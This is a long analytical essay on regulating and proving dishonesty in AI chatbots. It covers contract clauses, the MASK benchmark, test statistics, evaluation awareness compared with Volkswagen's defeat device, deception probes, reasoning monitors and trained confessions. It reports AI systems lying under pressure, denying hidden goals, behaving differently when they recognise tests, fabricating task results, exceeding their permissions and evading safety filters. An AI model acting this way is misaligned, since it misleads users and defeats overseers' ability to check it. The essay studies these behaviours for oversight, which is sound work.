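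The Department of Energy (2026), in a letter with the same title as the memo, published the clause it uses in its own contracts. The clause turns the order's demand that models be truthful into a requirement that a system be "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, not that the answers will be true. These processes include curated data, suitable tests and safeguards against invented content.

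A contractor can therefore show compliance largely through documents. It must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the system's capabilities and known weaknesses, an account of how it handles data, and guidance for users. It must also give users a way to report wrong answers, recheck the system every year, and provide its test methods and results on request.

The clause sets no maximum error rate, but the letter advises contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their requirements, so an individual contract might have one. If the department finds "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at its own expense. If the contractor fails to fix a serious breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

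These are real penalties, but they mostly enforce good process. A vendor whose model often gave false answers could still comply if it had tested the model sensibly, disclosed its weaknesses and responded to complaints. A rule like this may be close to the best available for a general-purpose model that officials consult about thousands of subjects. A legislature or a contract can set a much more precise rule for a chatbot that sells concert tickets.

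### A clause for the ticket chatbot

A truthfulness clause for the ticket seller could have four parts. The figures are only illustrative.

1. Statements covered: anything the chatbot tells a customer about how many seats remain or how fast they are selling. The chatbot must express these claims as numbers, and if it mentions one part of the hall, it must also give the total for the whole hall.
2. Source of truth: the seller's seat database at the time of the message, corrected for any errors discovered later. Seats that the seller is holding back count as remaining. A number is acceptable if it was correct at any point in the previous minute.
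3. Tolerated error rate: one false statement in 10,000 each month. The limit applies separately to messages sent to customers who have seen a price and kept talking instead of buying.
4. Remedy: the seller must inform every customer who bought after a false statement and offer a full refund. If it exceeds the tolerated rate, it must also pay a penalty and stop the chatbot from mentioning seats until it has fixed the fault.

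The coverage rule addresses the claim about row F by specifying which fact the chatbot must not omit. It also prohibits vague warnings that seats may be running low. Counting the seats held back stops the seller from using its own database to make seats look scarce.

Without the separate limit for customers who keep talking, thousands of accurate messages to decisive buyers could hide a high error rate in messages to hesitant ones. The seller can automatically check every logged message against the database, so it does not need to estimate the rate from a sample. An outside examiner without the logs would have to work out how many test conversations are enough to estimate it.

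The refund does not depend on the error rate. A customer who received the only false statement that month would still get her money back, even if an outdated lookup caused the error and the seller had taken every reasonable precaution. This is stricter than the standard in *Truthful AI*, which would not penalise a falsehood that the system could not have recognised. The extra strictness seems fair because a refund costs the seller little and involves no accusation of fraud. The penalty, which carries some blame, applies only when errors are frequent enough to suggest that the seller failed to control its chatbot.

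The clause does not cover the compliment about the customer's ear for music, and a chatbot barred from falsely claiming scarcity may flatter people more. The seller could extend the clause to claims about prices, discounts and other buyers, because it has records of those too. It has no records to check such a compliment against, so flattery would still be left to the general law on misleading and unfair practices.

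### Questions without a seat database

Suppose that in mid-2020 a public health agency had wanted its chatbot to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne, a case that Evans and colleagues mention as hard to verify. A legislature could easily have defined the statements covered as anything the chatbot said about how the virus spread. But there was no equivalent of the seat database to check them against. In March, the World Health Organization had told the public that the virus was not airborne, a position it later changed. If the clause had named the organisation's advice as the source of truth, an adjudicator would have counted a correct warning as an error.

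The clause's error rate and penalty both depend on a reliable source of truth. Without one, nobody can tell which statements to count as errors, and the penalty would fall on whoever disagreed with the official view. Political questions can be even harder to judge, because more evidence may not settle them. Economists have studied for decades whether minimum wages reduce employment, and well-informed people still reach opposite conclusions.

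A clause could still cover what a chatbot says about the evidence. If the chatbot claims that most economists in a particular survey expected job losses, an examiner can check the survey. If it presents one answer as certain, an examiner can judge that overconfident without deciding which answer is right. But a chatbot could pass both tests while citing only surveys that favour one side.

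## Can testing show that a system does not deceive?

The drafted clause is workable because the ticket seller has a record of every seat and every message. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot may go on sale has no customer messages yet, so it has to hold test conversations. Comparing the chatbot's answers with a seating plan shows which ones are false, but not which ones are lies or how the chatbot will treat two million real customers.

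### Telling lies from errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from errors by questioning a model under two conditions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One conversation contains a neutral question about the fact. Another contains a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request to draft a press statement that the truth would undermine.

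The model answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, also answers two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. If they conflict, the model has no belief on the matter and cannot lie about it. A second language model then reads the answer given under pressure and extracts its claim, S. The answer is a lie if S differs from B, and the belief is inaccurate if B differs from the truth. For example, a model that puts the poverty rate at 9% both with and without pressure is honest but wrong, because the rate was 11.4%.

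This gives a court a usable definition of belief, but not of intent. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement made with the intent that somebody believe it. They do not test for that intent but build it into the examples by choosing situations in which the output would plausibly mislead someone. A claimant could not use a MASK score to prove intent.

The researchers tested thirty models. Of the ten whose lie rates appear in the main results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many answers were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A developer therefore cannot cite a model's high scores on factual questions as evidence that it does not lie.

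The ticket chatbot resembles a group of examples in which the instructions privately give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues skip the neutral questions in these examples and assume that the model believes what it has just read. This shortcut is reasonable for a benchmark, but a seller could dispute the assumption in court. An examiner could avoid that dispute by asking the chatbot neutrally how many seats remain.

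MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so "Only two seats left in row F" would pass, as would the compliment about the customer's ear for music. Evasion also passes, because the honesty score is the share of answers that are not lies. A chatbot that refused to tell an inspector how many seats were left would therefore get full marks for honesty. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, which ranks models on 500 unpublished examples, between 25% and 35% of answers are evasive or come from a model with no clear belief.

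### Higher scores since 2025

Recent models do much better. The top honesty score on the Scale Labs ranking was about 96% in October 2026, compared with about 60% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's test results, gives Claude Mythos Preview 95.4%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty in 1.90% of cases, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5.

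The xAI figures are not comparable with the 63.0% for Grok 2, because xAI changed the grading so that an answer does not count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, since obvious role-play deceives nobody. But it lets the company decide what counts as obvious role-play in a test of its own product.

Developers also train models for the trait the benchmark measures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies, and reports that training the model to be honest reduces it. The model may have become more honest in general, but part of the improvement may be limited to situations like those in MASK. Testing on the unpublished examples cannot distinguish these possibilities, because those examples come from the same process as the published ones. It can detect a model that has memorised the questions, but not one that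 is honest only on this kind of question.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview without figures of an independent check still under way, describes tests of seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which more computing power goes with less honesty, but two are highly accurate and far more honest than the pattern predicts. If that holds up, honesty depends on choices that developers make, and a legislature would need that to be true before making developers responsible for it.

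### An adviser with a reason to exaggerate

The pressure in MASK comes from the wording of a prompt. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the AI model a conflict of interest whose size can be set exactly. It uses an economic model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify.

In ticket terms, let ω be the share of the hall that has sold, from 0 to 1. The customer chooses an action a and does best when a = ω. The adviser knows ω and does best when a = ω + b, where b is its bias. Their payoffs are

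customer: −(a − ω)²  adviser: −(a − ω − b)².

A customer who knows about the bias will not trust a precise figure. The theory predicts that the adviser can credibly convey only which of a few ranges ω falls into. If there are N ranges, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N and each later one is 4b longer than the one before. With b = 0.12, at most two ranges are possible, of lengths 0.26 and 0.74, because with three the first would have a negative length. The adviser can therefore credibly say only whether more or less than 26% of the hall has sold.

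The eight models in the study instead stated the true number plus their bias. With no bias, every report was exact. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With a bias of 0.12, a model that reported this way would describe a hall that was 60% sold as 72% sold.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as revealing too much, because the messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Most customers do not know a seller's exact bias, so for them every such report would be an overstatement. A test that measures how informative a chatbot is could therefore give a high score to one that breaches a truthfulness standard in every sentence. The models also revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt stressed honesty or told them to maximise their own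 payoff, which suggests that a seller achieves little by adding "be honest" to its chatbot's instructions.

The researchers fixed their main design, 12,000 calls to four models, before collecting any messages. They later added four more models and other prompts, for 39,569 calls in all. Fixing the design in advance stops a tester from running many analyses and publishing the most flattering one. They also had to leave Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results, because 16.4% of its replies broke the required format and they had set the limit at 10% in advance.

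One study's scoring program misread GPT-5.5's messages. In some added tests, the prompt gave the number of ranges the theory allows, and GPT-5.5 stated the correct ranges in 80% of its 200 messages at the smallest bias. But the program took only the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and scored the messages as nearly uninformative. The error reversed the study's central claim until the researchers noticed it, and they write that nothing inside the scoring method could have revealed it. A defendant accused based on a test like this should get the transcripts as well as the scores.

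### Dishonesty as a software defect

Software engineers have long specified defects, tested for them and retested after repairs. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes treating dishonest reports the same way. It defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a situation that requires faithful communication. The tester compares the system's judgment of a proposition with its output, and records a bug if one affirms the proposition and the other denies it.

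The definition of a bug excludes bluffing in a game that permits it and citing a source that the model wrongly judges to be real. It also excludes implied claims, omissions and misplaced confidence. Excluding misplaced confidence matters in practice, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

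The proposal's most useful feature for lawyers is a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose an agent reports that all software tests passed, while the log shows that one failed. The report is false, but without evidence of what the model had judged when it wrote it, such as its written reasoning, Xiao and colleagues would call the report's honesty inconclusive. The ticket chatbot's answer of "two", when its lookup showed forty, would often get the same verdict. An inconclusive verdict would defeat a claim in deceit but not one under the FTC's deception test.

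The proposal calls for reporting inconclusive cases separately, since a developer could otherwise reduce its count of bugs by making the model's reasoning harder to see. It also calls for testing the finished product, not only the model inside it. For example, the developer of the ticket model might find no fault with it, even though the seller's software passed it an old seat count or summarised "forty, of which two in row F" as "two". The proposal is a research agenda with no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often the verdict would be inconclusive.

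### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose an examiner holds 3,000 test conversations with the ticket chatbot and finds no false seat count. If p is the chance of a false count in any one conversation, the chance of a clean run of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

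If an examiner tests a chatbot 3,000 times and finds no deception, the examiner can say that it probably misleads customers in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of clean tests. If the chatbot then has two million conversations, a rate just under the limit would mean almost 2,000 misled customers.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the examiner wrote thirty scripts and ran each a hundred times, and the chatbot responds to each script in much the same way every time, the tests provide little more evidence than thirty conversations would, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. If only a tenth of the test customers hesitated, the examiner has 300 relevant conversations, and the limit for hesitant customers is 1%.

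The drafted clause limits false statements to one in 10,000 for customers who keep talking. To check that limit without the seller's logs, an examiner would need about 30,000 conversations with such customers and no false count in any of them. If one false count turned up, the examiner would need about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same conclusion. Software can run that many conversations in a day or so, but only with simulated customers, who may not hesitate the way people do.

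A developer can also get a clean result by repeating the test often enough. A chatbot that deceives in 0.1% of conversations has about a one in twenty chance of passing a test of 3,000 conversations. If the developer tests twenty slightly different versions, all with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The certificate for that version would look the same as one for an honest product that passed on its first attempt. A rule that relies on test results therefore has to require developers to register their tests beforehand and report all of them.

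### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read two million conversations, so a regulator would probably use another model to grade them. Suppose 0.1% of the conversations contain a false claim, and the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| No false claim | 19,980 | 1,978,020 | 1,998,000 |
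| Total | 21,780 | 1,978,220 | 2,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 21,780 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Honest conversations are so common that the 1% the grader wrongly flags outnumber all the deceptive ones, so the low share of correct flags does not mean the grader is bad. A prosecutor who presented the flags as a count of lies would overstate the problem more than tenfold.

If the grader's error rates are known, a statistician can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the statistician assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% when it was really 0.9%, the formula would give a rate of deception slightly below zero.

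Ren and colleagues checked their automated grading against human labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed in 86.4% of cases. That was enough to show that Grok 2 lied far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would not be enough to compare models that lie in one or two cases in a hundred. If xAI's revised dataset has about a thousand questions, like the published part of MASK, the change from 0.67% to 1.90% amounts to about twelve answers, and a few grading errors could account for much of it.

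Checking every flagged message about seat counts against the database removes the false alarms and leaves the 1,800 real cases. To find the 200 missed cases, the seller would have to check every message, as the clause expects. No such database exists for flattery or hints, so people would have to read the flagged conversations, and they would find nothing wrong in about eleven out of twelve. A flag can justify an investigation, but by itself it falls well short of the civil standard of proof.

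### Why test results may not carry over to use

Testers can raise or lower the measured lie rate by their choice of prompts. Ren and colleagues wrote the MASK prompts to provoke lies, so a 40% lie rate on MASK does not mean that a model lies to 40% of its users. A developer could get a low rate for the ticket chatbot by testing it only with decisive buyers. The law should therefore specify the test conversations as well as the pass mark.

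A result also applies only to the version tested. Xiao and colleagues propose repeating the tests whenever a developer updates the model, changes the software around it or gives it new tools. New models are usually better at most things, but they can be less honest. Grok 4.6 did worse on honesty than Grok 4.5, according to xAI's own figures.

The most awkward problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. To avoid triggering it, Ren and colleagues rejected prompts with names like "ABC Company" or "John Doe", which a model might take as a sign that nobody would really be deceived. Models have since become better at noticing tests, or at least more inclined to mention them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model remarked on being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did.

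Such remarks are an imperfect measure, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for the model of that name, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than recent predecessors, but that data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. It adds that Anthropic was confident the Petri result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem. It also objects that the models which grade the tests come largely from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

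Test results are weaker evidence if the system can tell when it is being tested. If the ticket chatbot recognises 80% of the test conversations and is always truthful in those, 3,000 conversations without deception provide only as much evidence as 600, and the upper limit on its deception rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. In practice the problem is worse, because the examiner does not know what share of the tests the chatbot recognises.

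Developers can also examine conversations that are not tests. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Such monitoring has the realism that tests lack, but it counts only the misconduct that the monitor detects. It also finds misconduct only after it has happened, when it may already have harmed someone.

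### Products that recognise a test

Regulators have dealt before with a product that met the rules only during tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

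US law calls such software a defeat device, which the EPA defines as a feature that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, for instance where the feature is needed to protect the engine from damage. Manufacturers must disclose features that weaken the controls when they apply for approval. The Clean Air Act prohibits selling or installing a part if one of its principal effects is to defeat the controls and the seller or installer knows or should know that this is its use.

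The definition concerns what the device does, so the EPA did not have to ask whether a car intended to deceive anyone. That makes it a promising model for AI. A comparable rule would require a regulator to prove that:

- the system breaks a stated standard more often in ordinary use than in tests
- signs of being tested cause the difference
- the difference has no legitimate explanation
- the developer knew of it, or should have

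To establish whether signs of a test change a system's answers, an examiner could hold every conversation twice, once with those signs and once without. Suppose the ticket chatbot gives no false seat counts in 3,000 conversations that mention an audit and thirty in 3,000 otherwise identical ones that do not. If mentioning the audit made no difference, the chance that all thirty would occur in the conversations without it would be about one in a billion, the same as getting thirty heads in a row. Even ten false counts, all in the conversations without the mention, would be strong evidence that it made a difference.

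The comparison fails if the chatbot also recognises the conversations meant to contain no signs of a test, because it will then behave honestly in both sets and wrongly pass. The equivalent of testing a car on ordinary roads is to compare the test conversations with logged customer conversations, which a court could order the seller to produce. But real customers differ from test customers in many ways, and the seller would blame any gap on those differences.

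Legitimate reasons for behaving differently in tests will be more common with AI systems than with engines. A chatbot may properly refuse to complete a purchase when it sees a dummy card number, and a model may reasonably take more risks in a sandbox, where a mistake harms nobody. The exception should cover differences like these, but not a difference in whether the chatbot tells the truth about seats, because there is no good reason to be more truthful to an auditor than to a customer.

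The developer's knowledge is the hardest element to carry over. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators could find the instructions. A learned system can pick up the same habit without written instructions if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. The "should have known" part of the American rule would still work. A developer that had seen its model's output mention being tested, but never compared the model's behaviour with and without cues that suggest a test, would find it hard to claim ignorance.

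### Who tests, and what happens after a failure

Developers now mostly test their own models. Anthropic ran most of its Claude Opus 5 evaluations itself, with some help from outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute. States have started to involve outsiders, Illinois through an audit law and California through a registry of auditors. Florida has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

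An outside auditor solves the problem of a company assessing its own system, unless the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine. What the auditor checks matters as much. If the ticket developer's test plan included no hesitant customers, an auditor who only confirmed that the developer had followed the plan would miss the false seat counts.

Testing also needs to have consequences. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more of what the company calls deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. Saachi Jain,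 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor in other ways: it was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permissions with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

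The decision shows that a developer can detect a decline in honesty before release and act on it, at some commercial cost. It is less useful as a precedent for regulators. Neither report gives the rate of deceptive behaviour or the rate OpenAI would have accepted, so an outsider cannot tell whether the standard was strict or the model was unusually deceptive. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond, and it could decide differently next time.

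xAI did decide differently, with a published number. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's risk framework set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose own model card gave a rate of 71.9%. The company explained that the model was meant for programming and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not raise serious concerns.

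That may be a fair point about the risk, but the FTC could treat the 50% limit as a promise, like a published behaviour specification. OpenAI, by contrast, never published its limit. A statute could remove that difference by requiring developers to publish their limits before testing.

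## Can evidence from inside a model prove or disprove dishonesty?

A published limit on dishonesty is of little use if the test for it misses lies, which can happen when a model detects that it is being tested. A regulator might therefore look for evidence inside the model, in the numbers it computes while it writes or in its own account of what it did. The developer's training records are a more conventional source and may be more useful in court.

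### How a probe reads a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that combines these numbers into one score. If h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and c is a constant, the probe's estimate of the chance that the model is being dishonest is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c)),

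where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

To find the weights, researchers need examples of the same model being honest and dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, covering sixteen types of deception from white lies to forgery. The researchers choose the weights that best separate the activations under the two instructions. They then set a threshold above which a score counts as a lie. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.

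In the ticket case, an expert would run a hesitant customer's conversation through the model and read the score at the words "two seats remain". A high score would suggest that the model was in a state similar to the one it is in when it lies on instruction.

### What probes have detected

The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on models that deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe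 caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

Probe accuracy also depends on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on very small models, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on larger ones and exceeded 90% on models that reason before answering.

Lies that a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it was instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained thirteen models to have a hidden habit, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They scored probes by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 type of probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A newer probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.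 The ticket chatbot also learned its habit in training, but from rewards rather than examples of lying, and nobody knows whether that makes its lies easier or harder to detect.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results a few months later in *Telling FIBS*. They used 163,016 training conversations and more complex probes, some of which read several layers and many words at once. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study. On five of the eight, the probe scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial at least 90% of the time. But a much simpler method did about as well on average. It asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

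A probe can usually score lies above honest statements and still miss many lies at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested a probe on AI agents' reports on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The probe ranked deceptive reports above honest ones 97.9% of the time, but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive ones when the researchers allowed a 1% false alarm rate.

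| Study | What the probe examined | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | The 2025 scenarios, with a corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' reports to users | 56.8% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same reports, with a stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denials of a hidden goal to enterprise customers | 94% | 2% |
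| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denials of the same goal to free users | 2% | 2% |

The last two rows concern one model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved normally. When a free user asked about a hidden goal, the model denied having one, and the probe flagged these denials no more often than honest statements. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may, in a sense, "believe" that it has no such goal.

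A probe measures a model's state during one conversation, which seriously limits its use to a regulator who wants to examine a disposition. The model would still have steered the next enterprise customer, but the probe found no sign of that in the model's conversations with free users. An auditor therefore still has to find the conversations in which the model lies.

### What a probe may be tracking instead of belief

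A poorly trained probe can make a lying model look sincere. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model played a game in which it saw a secret number, 0 or 1, and earned rewards for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret number, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true number and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could have learned to read either one. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, and the probe was almost perfectly wrong, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

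The seller's expert could make this mistake, deliberately or not, by training a probe only on conversations with decisive buyers, who always get the right seat count. With a hesitant customer, the probe might detect the number the chatbot was about to write. The expert would then testify that the model believed the hall was nearly full. The customer's expert could train a probe on other conversations and get the opposite result. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes that were both perfect on honest conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive ones.

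Even the better probe did not establish belief. The secret number was in the model's instructions, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it, much as a probe might find a copy of "forty" from the ticket chatbot's lookup. Jayabahu does not claim that the model used this information. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model had deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone.

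A more basic problem is that nobody can measure a probe's error rate without examples that are definitely lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough of them. A model that says something false may be playing a role, its instructions may have changed what it takes to be true, or it may be reacting by reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator, presumably without considering what the predator thinks. The ticket chatbot may write "two" in much the same way whenever a customer hesitates, and a probe that detects calculated lies might not detect reflexive ones. Cooney and colleagues also point out that identifying confirmed lies is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

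Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining belief through evidence. Under one of their criteria, a model believes a fact if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a lookup. By that criterion, the ticket chatbot's "two" is a knowing falsehood, and the customer can prove it from the logs without a probe. The definition does not cover intent or statements that are true but misleading, so it would not help with the claim about row F.

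### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal more than a probe score. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to believe its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When the user asked directly about their gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer and should deny knowing it.

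If the ticket chatbot had written "forty seats left, but she is hesitating, so I will say two", a jury would probably treat that much like an incriminating email. Software can search for such passages. OpenAI reports that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on programming tests. In the study by Cooney and colleagues, another model that read the reasoning detected lies that models had been trained to tell with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far higher than any probe achieved. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this method.

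Reasoning that contains nothing incriminating is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave things out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, did not seem to make the model's reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor at the scale then in use. Another OpenAI article presented models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as reassuring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

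OpenAI found this largely in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a monitor finds fewer admissions in Astra's reasoning, the model may be behaving better or revealing less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

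### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for its honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

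OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this seems to be a share of all answers, not only of those that broke instructions. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. Most of the failures to confess happened because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train confessions at large scale.

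Courts tend to trust damaging admissions because people seldom make them unless they are true. That reason does not apply to a model that is rewarded for admitting things, so a court would have to rely on measured error rates, including the rate of false confessions. A confession is also mainly about whether the model followed its instructions. If the ticket chatbot confessed that it had given the wrong number, that would not by itself prove it knew the number was wrong at the time, because it might have found the error afterwards by comparing its message with the lookup.

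### The training record

The developer's training record includes the reward design, the training data, the results of internal tests and the behaviour specification. It is the least novel of these sources because it shows what people did and knew, and courts already infer a company's knowledge from design documents, test reports and emails. Jeremiah Park's account of what Michael Coscia had asked for was evidence of this sort, and so would be an engineer's memo warning that a product was failing.

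In the ticket case, the reward for completed sales proves little on its own about what the developer knew, but other records could prove more. The training data might contain old sales conversations with false claims of scarcity. The developer might have promised accurate seat counts in the behaviour specification, which would show that it had considered the issue. The most valuable document would be a test report showing that the model gave false counts to hesitant customers. If the seller's managers received that report before the customer bought her ticket, it could supply the proof of knowledge missing from her claim in deceit.

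Dates therefore matter, as does what the industry knew. OpenAI's December 2025 article on confessions explains that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. Like the experiments of Williams and colleagues, it makes ignorance a weaker excuse for any developer that later trained on similar rewards. An ordinary test log can also provide such evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents that couldn't forward a label for returning a cabinet because the file was unreadable. One told the user. The other made up a label, sent it, reported success, and got the higher score for completing the task. A developer that saw such a result and kept training with the same scoring would have had warning that the scoring could reward fabrication.

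The training record does not establish what the model aimed at or whether it believed a particular statement was false. Companies write these documents and may do so with a lawsuit in mind. A developer that never tested how its model treats hesitant customers will have no damaging report, so a rule that relies on the training record has to require the tests as well.

### Element of an offence or supporting proof

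Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many from a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example with 95% probability. The strong hope roughly corresponds to what is needed when a statute makes the model's belief an element of an offence, because somebody then has to prove that belief. If the statute is about false statements or the company's knowledge, internal evidence only has to strengthen a case that rests on other facts, which is closer to the weak hope.

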